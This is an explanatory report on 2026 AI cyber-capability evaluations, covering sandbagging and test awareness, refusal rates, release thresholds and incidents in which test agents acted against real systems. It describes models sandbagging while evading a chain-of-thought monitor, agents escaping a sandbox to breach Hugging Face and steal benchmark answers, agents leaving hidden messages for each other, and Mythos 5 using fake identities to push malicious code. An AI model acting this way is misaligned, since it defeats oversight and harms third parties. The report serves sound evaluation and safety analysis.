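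Failures also go out of date. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, completed none of the long attack scenarios in Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of that model. Seven months later, Astra completed nine of the ten. Astra was much more capable, but the test setup may also have contributed to the older model's zero. Irregular had cautioned in its *Model Evaluation* of the previous version, GPT-5.2-Codex, that finding that model's upper limit might require different supporting software and elicitation. A new kind of tool can overturn a result just as quickly, as happened when Sperisen and colleagues gave agents the challenges from RAND's trial.

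Some failures are still good evidence that a model lacks an ability. If larger budgets bring no further progress, increasing them again is unlikely to help. A model that fails the simple tasks that a dangerous task depends on probably cannot do the dangerous task either.

### Can evaluators detect sandbagging?

A larger budget would not correct failures caused by sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test.

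OpenAI tested whether Astra could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without being detected. The researchers told it to do worse on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. A monitor model then looked for signs of sandbagging in Astra's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Both Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instruction, and accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent.

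When the researchers also told the models to hide what they were doing, the monitor still caught Sol nearly every time. It caught Astra less than 11 percent of the time, and never on a set of 50 software-engineering tasks. OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which could see the answers as well as the reasoning, caught almost no sandbagging by either model on the multiple-choice questions. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

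Astra did all this because it was told to, so the experiment measured its ability rather than its inclination. On the multiple-choice questions, just telling Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning did not make it hide the sandbagging. But the experiment's result means that a chain of thought with no sign of sandbagging is poor evidence that Astra tried its best.

A monitor can also read only what the model writes down, and Astra needs to write down less than earlier models. In AISI's tests without written reasoning, Astra had a 50% success rate on competition mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes. Sol reached that rate only on problems that take people under 4 minutes. AISI warned that contamination might have inflated Astra's result.

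Another experiment gave OpenAI some reassurance. Astra had to solve difficult mathematics problems in secret while doing a programming task, and a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions always noticed. OpenAI therefore thinks that Astra cannot hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls this claim unjustified. The criticism is reasonable, because the claim rests on Astra's failures in a test, and Astra might have succeeded with other instructions or more practice. Even if OpenAI is right, the finding offers little protection against sandbagging, since giving a wrong answer takes hardly any reasoning.

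### Models that recognise a test

A model that deliberately underperformed only in tests would have to recognise them, and Astra sometimes does. OpenAI had Astra redo the final step of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own past work. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. In the original conversations, which involved several models doing real work, the rate was 0.76 percent.

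GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of being aware that it was being tested than its predecessor did, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's safety report for the model. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found much higher rates in scenarios designed to reveal deception and sabotage, where Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. These figures count only awareness that a model puts into words, so the true rates could be higher. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

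Test awareness is a bigger problem when measuring how a model tends to behave than when measuring what it can do. A model that detects a test may behave well only for that reason, or behave worse because it treats the situation as unreal. In AISI's simulated hacking tests, Astra sometimes attacked systems outside its assignment. It had often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its behavior.

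In a capability test, by contrast, recognising the test lowers the score only if the model also decides to hold back. An agent working on a capture-the-flag puzzle will almost certainly notice that it is being tested, but it still has to find the flag. High awareness of being tested is therefore not evidence of sandbagging, though it removes one obstacle to it.

OpenAI checked whether test awareness could explain why Astra behaved better than Sol on the coding tasks. Astra had 53 percent fewer serious violations than Sol across all the tasks, and 57 percent fewer when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved well only because it detected a test, but the check could not exclude cases in which a model detected the test without mentioning it.

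### What OpenAI's refusal rates measure

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests for prohibited help with hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. The 95 percent intervals are 88.4 to 94.4 percent for Astra and 53.9 to 64.1 percent for Sol, so the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

However, the size of the difference depends on how OpenAI chose the requests. It used other AI models to write prompts that would get past the defences of earlier GPT models, so it expected Sol to do badly. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which makes it less likely that Astra had learned to recognise them. Neither figure estimates how often the models refuse real users. A different set of requests would have produced different rates, just as refusal rates for explosives requests varied with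 the purpose the testers gave.

OpenAI also ran this test without the filters and monitoring that surround the model in public use. An ordinary user would have to get past those as well, so the deployed system probably blocks more than 91.5 percent of such requests. On the other hand, a user can ask more than once. If a model refuses each request independently with probability r, the chance that it answers at least one of n requests is

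1 − rⁿ

If a model refuses 91.5 percent of requests and each outcome is independent, someone who makes ten requests has about a 59 percent chance of getting at least one answer, though that answer may be useless. The real chance could be much lower, because a model may refuse the same request every time and the developer may ban someone who keeps asking.

Outside testers have found ways past some models' safeguards, including those of the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Four private organisations tested Astra's safeguards for OpenAI and found no failure that was serious by the company's criteria. This is good news, but how much it shows depends on how hard they tried, and it may not apply to the next model. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra less resistant to attempts to get past its safeguards, and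 adjusted its refusals in response.

### One model with several refusal rates

The difference between refusing a task and being unable to do it is easiest to see when a developer changes the safeguards on a single model. OpenAI offers approved defenders a form of access called Daybreak Blue, which allows more security work than the public version. In one set of tasks, models had to write an exploit to prove that a flaw was real. Astra completed 2.4 percent of these tasks with ordinary access and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue, while Sol completed 5 percent and 90 percent. Astra, the more capable model, did slightly worse than Sol with ordinary access because it refused more.

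SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a similar case in biology. An early variant with the outer filters off rarely refused a dangerous kind of request. SecureBio told OpenAI and later received an updated variant that refused every time.

Refusals can also distort capability scores. On a 60-question biology test, Astra scored 63 percent if refusals counted as wrong answers and 90 percent if they counted as right ones. OpenAI's threshold for concern was 80 percent, so whether Astra reached it depended on how refusals were counted. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its own scores, which here would give about 86 percent. OpenAI uses the highest figure to avoid underestimating the model.

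OpenAI's launch results for Astra's hacking ability largely avoid this problem because they describe the model with Daybreak Blue access. Measuring what a stranger could get from the public model requires a different test.

### Why open weights change the inference

The refusals of a closed model are useful partly because the developer can still watch for misuse, repair weaknesses, ban users and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then copy the model, run it in private and remove its safeguards, so a refusal rate measured at release applies only to people who don't modify the model.

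Failed capability tests are also harder to rely on when a model is released openly. Evaluators may have a few weeks and the tools available at the time. After the release, other people can retrain the model, connect it to better software or spend far more on tokens, for as long as copies exist. If someone then discovers a dangerous ability, the developer can't restrict access as it could with a closed model, so the evaluators would have needed to find that ability before the release.

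Open release also has substantial benefits. Organisations can run an open-weight model on their own machines without sending data to its developer, adapt it to a particular job, and pay only for the computing. The developer cannot change or retire a model an organisation depends on. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own work, requires access to the weights.

Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used them to defend itself against the intrusion by OpenAI's models in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A security team without something like Daybreak Blue access may get more help from an open model than from a stronger closed one that refuses its requests.

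### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI measures the gap by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as the open one and comparing their release dates. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on 70 isolated tasks. On the simulated networks it matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it covers only a few networks. Lyptus estimated the gap at 5.7 months, which is within AISI's July range.

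A short gap in months can still be a large gap in ability. If time horizons double every d months, a lag of L months means that the best closed models can complete tasks

2^(L/d)

times as long. With AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months for d, a lag of 4 to 7 months corresponds to tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. By July the real difference was probably greater, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had far exceeded the trend in April, and the open models were matching closed models from before that jump. AISI says its estimate does not predict whether open models will make the same jump.

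The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the open models. AISI did not adjust its set-up to get the best from them, and it gave every model the same number of tokens rather than the same amount of money. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone with $85 could pay for about 70 runs of that length with DeepSeek's model. If extra tokens or attempts keep helping, the gap at equal cost is smaller than the one AISI measured.

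AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to prepare, since they can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

### Kimi K3

The next leading open-weight model was Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their first results on it on 23 July 2026, before Moonshot released the weights. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released them under a custom licence.

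According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 was well behind the best US models but ahead of GLM-5.2. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 failed to run its own code with any of the 41 flaws, while the best US models did so with 20 on average.

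However, Kimi K3 did complete The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. That success is more informative than the nine failures because it shows that a model anyone can now download can take over a small, weakly defended network by itself, once someone has given it access. Mythos Preview had become the first model to do this only three months earlier. Kimi K3 is probably much less reliable than the best two US models, which succeeded in six and seven of their ten attempts, but the exact 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate runs from 0.3 to 45 percent.

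The zero on ExploitBench is a weaker result than it may appear. The model succeeded on none of the 41 flaws, but the same method gives an upper limit of about 9 percent on its success rate, and only for that set-up. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Anyone with the weights can now try other methods and larger budgets.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, and the two institutes had turned off the safeguards on the US models, so their comparison measured what the models could do. An ordinary user might see a different ranking, as Kassianik and colleagues did on Cybench, where Claude Fable 5 scored below an open-weight model because of refusals.

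## How do test results become decisions about release?

Large AI developers state in advance which abilities would lead them to take stronger precautions, then use test results to judge whether a new model has them. Even good results need interpretation, because the definitions describe real attacks and the tests use safe substitutes. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest level on the company's scale for hacking ability. It released the model two days later with extra safeguards.

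### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer promises to take stronger precautions. The Frontier Model Forum treats it as a compromise between a compute threshold and a risk threshold. A compute threshold is based on how much computing power went into training a model, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A risk threshold limits the likelihood or severity of the harm itself, but nobody can yet estimate these reliably. Meta starts from particular outcomes, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected company network, and lists the abilities a model would need to cause them.

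*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists the cyber thresholds in force at the start of 2026. Anthropic and Google DeepMind published revised frameworks during that year, so the wording of their thresholds may have changed.

| Developer and level | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove obstacles to large-scale hacking, by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |
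| OpenAI, Critical (first condition) | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", with no human intervention |
| OpenAI, Critical (second condition) | Plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against "hardened targets", given only a broad goal |
| Anthropic, cyber operations | "Significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding new chains of zero-days or running large intrusions that are hard to detect |
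| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Give "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |

OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it meets either of two conditions. Both concern what the model can do by itself, regardless of what help attackers already have. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm the model adds, so a very capable model could stay below it if equally good tools were already common. Anthropic's threshold covers both models that attack alone and models that help people attack.

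Jackson and colleagues want measurable criteria instead of vague words such as "sufficient" and "significantly", and a few developers have tried numerical ones. Magic's threshold includes cutting an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-days tenfold, and Meta's includes finding flaws that would take a team of human experts at least a month to find. Under OpenAI's 2023 draft, a model could qualify for a Medium rating, the level below High, if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on important hacking tasks. Later versions omitted this criterion.

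Numerical results still need interpretation. Among novices who finished an attack in RAND's trial, those with AI were 2.2 times faster, which might have counted as Medium under OpenAI's draft rule. But the difference was not statistically significant, and the rule did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be of a result.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was then unreleased. OpenAI based this judgement on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

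Taking precautions before the evidence is complete makes sense if missing a danger would cost much more than an unnecessary delay. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, H the cost of wrongly treating it as safe, and D the cost of precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. Precautions are worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × D

which is the same as

p > D / (D + H)

If H is 20 times D, a developer should act once p exceeds 1/21, or just under 5 percent. OpenAI published no such figures, but its "cannot rule out" standard also triggers precautions long before anyone is confident that the model is dangerous.

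OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Some delays that summer had causes other than the threshold. The company had already stopped some training for two weeks after other models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and it kept a large training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. Delays and extra computing needs give a developer some reason to avoid concluding that a model has crossed a threshold.

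On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were strong enough for release. The safeguards included more reliable refusals, stricter treatment of high-risk accounts and monitoring that can stop a task. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work, and approved defenders were to follow. Everyone else got the model with tighter limits. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

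A Critical rating therefore did not prevent release, but it meant that OpenAI had to argue that its safeguards would contain the dangerous ability, because it could no longer argue that the model lacked it. To test the safeguards argument, OpenAI considered scenarios such as the disruption of critical infrastructure and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. An internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. They relied on a report that the public has seen only in summary.

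### The evidence behind the Critical rating

OpenAI used automated benchmarks, including ExploitBench, but its strongest evidence came from long tests on real software. Its security experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code, common research tools and internet access. They supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the model away from dead ends. The tests were therefore better evidence of what the model can do on its own than most AI-assisted security research, in which a person directs the model.

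In the browser test described earlier, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer.

In the operating-system test, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control of the machine. An attacker would already need some access to the computer to use such an exploit. OpenAI's announcement describes the exploit as a combination of several flaws, but according to the system card published two days later, Astra used only one of the flaws it had found. Either would be serious, but an exploit that combines several flaws is usually harder to build.

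OpenAI described no other targets in these expert-led tests, and it withheld the names and settings of these two because some copies may still be unpatched. That is a good reason for secrecy, but without those details outsiders cannot judge how well protected the targets were.

### What do "hardened" and "many" mean?

Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, reached a more limited conclusion. It found that the model posed a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. For its browser test, Irregular switched off the sandbox, the same kind of protection that Astra escaped in OpenAI's test.

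Irregular's statement covered only its own tests, so it can be true even if Astra broke into a hardened browser elsewhere. The two companies tested different targets under different conditions. OpenAI gave Astra internet access and up to 64 subordinate agents, whereas Irregular's test environments had no public internet access. Astra might have beaten some of Irregular's hardest targets with OpenAI's set-up. Irregular also might not have called OpenAI's targets fully hardened.

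The requirement of "many" is harder to meet with only two products, so OpenAI's case depends on counting other results or on treating the two as examples of a wider ability. Sandbox Bench could be one of those other results. In this internal test, Astra broke into 10 of 22 software components and Sol into one, and nearly all the flaws involved were zero-days. But OpenAI says its security does not depend on these components, because stronger barriers surround them, so they are poor examples of hardened critical systems. Irregular's results add a database, a phone and other real products, though not fully hardened ones.

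| Reading of the first condition | Evidence in September 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Astra can break into some widely used products with their normal protections on | OpenAI's browser and operating-system tests | Yes |
| Astra can break into most well-protected products that testers try | Two successes at OpenAI, none on Irregular's hardest targets | Not shown |
| Astra can break into well-protected systems that run essential services | Neither company described a test on such a system | Not shown |

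OpenAI's summary is looser than its definition. It says that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", while the definition allows no human intervention. In the browser test, people noticed that the first target lacked some protections and asked Astra to try again on the official release. They gave no technical help, but a strict reader could count this as intervention. The summary also omits the requirement that the systems be critical.

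OpenAI did not say whether it thought Astra met the second condition, which concerns whole attacks. Its evidence for this condition in September was weaker because Irregular's long scenarios were simulations. The successes on AISI's Zero Energy network, which nobody was defending, came three months later.

On a literal reading, the published evidence does not prove that Astra was Critical, but OpenAI's conclusion is still reasonable as a cautious judgement. The tests set a lower bound on the model's ability, and success on two widely used products makes success on others likely. Waiting until the model passed every hard test would have delayed the safeguards until well after it became dangerous.

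Critical is also OpenAI's highest level, so a successor to Astra that is faster, cheaper and more reliable would get the same rating. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, called the High threshold vague and the Critical one "extremely high". Astra reached Critical less than 17 months after OpenAI published that version of the framework. Axios reported that most of the thresholds dated from 2023, when models were far from reaching them.

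### Absolute thresholds and marginal risk

OpenAI's Critical threshold is absolute, meaning that it doesn't depend on what other models can do. A developer could instead judge only the marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what is already available. Suppose a freely downloadable model can already take over a well-protected network, and a second developer wants to release an equally capable one. An absolute threshold would require the second developer to hold back, but a marginal test might allow the release because attackers could already use the first model.

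Reflection judged that Beam would have only a limited effect on cyber risk. This was closer to a judgement of marginal risk than of absolute risk, since it compared the model with others that people could already download. An absolute threshold as high as OpenAI's would have led to the same conclusion, because a model that fails most of the hard challenges is far from Critical. Beam is therefore an example of how a developer can reason about marginal risk, but it doesn't show which approach is better when the two lead to different conclusions.

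Comparing scores can also miss part of the marginal risk. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that Beam needs three to four times less computing power to run than many models of its class. If the price fell in proportion, an attacker with a fixed budget could make three to four times as many attempts. That would add to the risk even if Beam were no better than its rivals at any single task, unless an equally capable model was already as cheap. Reflection also reports that Beam refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests, but this offers little protection from someone who downloads the model and removes its safeguards.

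Defenders of marginal risk argue that withholding a model does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, while legitimate users lose a useful tool. Jackson and colleagues reply that comparing each model with the last one can gradually make an intolerable level of risk seem normal. Suppose that every developer accepts a release that raises the expected number of successful attacks by no more than 4 percent. After 20 such releases, the number could have grown by a factor of

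1.04²⁰ ≈ 2.2

though no developer had broken the rule. Two developers with similar models could also each point to the other's coming release as the reason why their own would add little.

A fixed baseline, like the 2021 one in OpenAI's biological and chemical tiers, prevents this drift. But a developer using a baseline that old will eventually have to hold back a model even though the danger is already widespread and releasing the model would add almost no risk. A developer could report both the total risk and the part its own release adds, and explain which one determined the decision.

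### Combining evidence with a Bayesian network

Most thresholds require a yes-or-no answer, even when test results conflict, as they did for Astra. Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to turn mixed evidence into a probability. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, called nodes, joined by arrows that show which facts affect which others. Each node has a set of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. When new evidence about one node arrives, a program recalculates the probabilities of the others.

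A small network for a model like Astra might have one node for whether the model can regularly break into hardened systems, with arrows to two test results. Suppose that analysts start with even odds. They think that a capable model would pass a browser test like OpenAI's 70 percent of the time and a less capable one 10 percent of the time. They also think that a capable model would fail all of an outside tester's hardest challenges 40 percent of the time, and a less capable one 95 percent of the time. If the model passes the first test and fails the second, the odds that it is capable become

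1 × (0.70 / 0.10) × (0.40 / 0.95) ≈ 2.9

or a probability of about 75 percent. The browser test alone would have given 88 percent. The failure lowers the estimate without cancelling the success, whereas a yes-or-no threshold would force the analysts to decide which test to believe.

The network can then add facts that no capability test measures. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a serious attacker gets past the safeguards. With full access, the attacker causes severe harm 10 percent of the time if the model is capable and 1 percent of the time if it is not. The chance of severe harm is

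0.05 × (0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.01) ≈ 0.004

or about 0.4 percent. If the developer published the model's weights and the attacker could remove the safeguards, the 0.05 would become 1 and the chance would rise to about 8 percent. The two releases have the same test scores but a twentyfold difference in risk.

All these numbers are invented, and real ones would be difficult to obtain. Jackson and colleagues suggest starting with experts' estimates and treating each as if it came from a small imaginary dataset. An expert who estimates a 20 percent success rate, with the weight of ten observations, contributes two imaginary successes in ten. If real tests then produce six successes in ten, the combined estimate is

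(2 + 6) / (10 + 10) = 0.40

More data gradually outweighs the expert's guess. For rare disasters, though, there may never be much data, so the result will depend mainly on which experts the analysts asked. The analysts could also leave out an important node, or treat two tests as independent when the same weakness in the set-up affected both.

Jackson and colleagues illustrate their method with phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to get passwords or access. They divide the risk into parts such as the quality of the messages, how well attackers choose their targets, and the defences against them. They expect early networks to be fairly small and to cover only a few of the most important thresholds. They do not propose a particular limit. Even a perfect network would give only a probability of harm, and someone would still have to decide how high a probability is acceptable.

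### Who decides?

For Astra, OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the most important tests, interpreted the results and approved the release. Irregular and other outside testers supplied evidence but had no vote on the release. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to specify measurable thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to Jackson and colleagues, but developers still write those thresholds themselves.

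The US government began creating its own test of AI models' hacking ability on 2 June 2026. President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and decide what level of ability would make a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, in consultation with other officials. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".

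The order also called for a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The government and the developer would choose those partners together. The order states that nothing in this section authorises mandatory licensing of new models.

Unlike a published benchmark, a classified test can draw on secret knowledge of real attacks, and developers can't train a model on its questions. But outsiders cannot check whether the tasks are realistic, whether the government tested the model at its full ability, or whether the threshold is sensible. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group. He argues that giving the government access is the only optional part, since the NSA applies the label through a test "you can't see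 or contest".

There is also dispute over how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis from a risk-intelligence company, attributes this restriction to pressure from the administration. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finalised the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) says it was still unpublished in mid-October. Developers and the public therefore cannot easily compare the government's standard with the companies' own.

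The government also acted outside the new arrangement. Ten days after the order, and three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, officials issued a directive about the company's models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, links the directive to national security concerns and a disagreement over a possible way to bypass the model's safeguards. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the directive "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts". If he is right, decisions are not necessarily tied more closely to test results when a government makes them instead of a company.

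### Should developers grade themselves?

The first objection to developers grading their own models is that they have a financial conflict of interest. A developer that finds a model too dangerous may lose months of sales, and it can avoid that finding by choosing easier tests, interpreting "many" strictly or rewriting the threshold. This can happen without dishonesty, because the definitions allow several reasonable answers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that people should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". Outsiders largely have to take Astra's safeguards on such faith, because they cannot read the full report that persuaded OpenAI's leaders.

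Developers can reply that they know their models best. They can test a model during training, switch off its safeguards and spend far more on computing than most outsiders can. OpenAI raised the alarm about Astra almost four weeks before release, and its own tests produced stronger evidence of danger than Irregular's. If the rating had depended only on Irregular's results, Astra might have stayed at High. OpenAI also gave Astra the stricter rating when a narrow reading of the company's definition would have allowed a milder one.

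This is a good argument for letting developers run tests, but a weaker one for letting them decide what the results mean. OpenAI's caution about the rating doesn't show that it was equally cautious in judging the safeguards, and its favourable judgement of the safeguards allowed the release to go ahead. Not all developers defend the present arrangement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, though he also wants protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions.

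An outside reviewer could leave the testing to the developer, then examine the complete results and make its own judgement about the threshold and the safeguards. For Astra, the reviewer would have needed the names and settings of the products OpenAI attacked, a record of any failed attempts, and the full safeguards report. OpenAI could have supplied these in confidence so that attackers would not learn which systems were still unpatched.

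## Can the tests themselves cause harm?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents in three separate sets of hacking tests acted against real organisations or people, although nobody running the tests had asked them to. The known damage was limited, but the incidents showed that making a cyber test realistic can conflict with keeping it safe. A realistic test needs hacking tools, some kind of network access and disabled safeguards, so a mistake can affect real systems.

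### Realism against containment

Evaluators normally run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent's commands can affect. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* warns that models become harder to evaluate safely as they become more capable. But evaluators also have good reasons to make their tests more realistic. Ghanem's *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) explains that AISI moved from public puzzles to its own simulated networks partly because the puzzles were too simple and poorly represented the monitoring that real attackers face.

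When a model is tested with its safeguards off, the sandbox has to provide the protection that refusals and filters provide in public use. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, therefore treats the test environment as part of the security boundary. A benchmark score measures how the model performed but not how well the environment contained it.

Adding barriers helps only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose that a sandbox has three barriers and that an agent gets past each of them in 10 percent of runs. If the barriers fail independently, the agent gets past all three in one run in a thousand. Over 1,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one escape is still

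1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If a single flaw defeats all three barriers, an escape happens in one run in ten. These rates are invented, but evaluators do run the same tests many times, so even rare failures matter.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well two models could exploit software flaws, without the filters that normally block dangerous activity (OpenAI, 2026). The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents had no direct internet access and could install software packages only through an internal service.

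On 8 July, agents used a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, might hold the benchmark's solutions, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its live systems to get them. The escape also undermined the measurement, because a model that steals the answers hasn't shown that it can solve the tasks.

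There had been warnings for weeks. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training runs in May were mistakenly given impossible tasks, which required files they could not reach. Some looked for ways around the network limits and began leaving messages for one another on the package service. In late June, staff traced a security alert to a run of the same benchmark but advised that it did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service. It fixed the flaws it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, one day before the new escape.

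Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems and disclosed it on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face did not yet know which model was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the main intrusion had ended, and disclosed its role two days later. It has since acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

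OpenAI withdrew the prototype from research use and tightened its network controls, which slowed its research somewhat. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to assess the models' behaviour. Siddik recounts that Hugging Face had difficulty responding because safeguards on commercial models blocked its analysis of the attack evidence. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to models with fewer restrictions on security work.

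OpenAI also concluded that the oversight it uses for its public products, which it had left off during the test, would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Evaluators have a reason to remove filters that block actions, because those filters lower capability scores. Monitoring that only alerts a person need not affect the score, unless information about the monitoring changes the model's behaviour. The measurement therefore did not require leaving monitoring off, and much of the danger came from that choice.

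### AISI's agents on the open internet

AISI's incident happened during a comparison of an existing simulated network with a new one. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access to let them download tools as a human attacker would, so the incident did not involve an escape. The agents' instructions identified the networks they could attack but did not cover what they were allowed to do on the internet.

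AISI reports that between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that several attempts only narrowly failed, and that they failed because people were vigilant.

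AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, about three days after the activity began, and staff contained the incident within about an hour. Later that day, AISI disabled access to the tested models for all users. It also briefed the NCSC, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind.

One cause was an error in the instructions that, in some runs, made the task appear impossible without going beyond its intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. Another cause was that AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

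Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would do this elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Internet access, which also weakened the containment, let agents affect each other's runs. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and OpenAI (2026) describes Sol reusing a login credential that another company's agent had left exposed. The usual confidence intervals would therefore be too narrow.

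It is also unclear whether later models are safer to test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer ones behaved better. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have recognised the test. Evaluators who cannot tell which explanation is right should not treat good behaviour as a reason to relax containment. There is also evidence against steady improvement. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

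### Irregular's configuration error

Irregular meant its capture-the-flag tests to have no internet connection, and the models were told they had none, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one test, the fictional target's name happened to match a real web address. A model attacked the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and used login details it found there.

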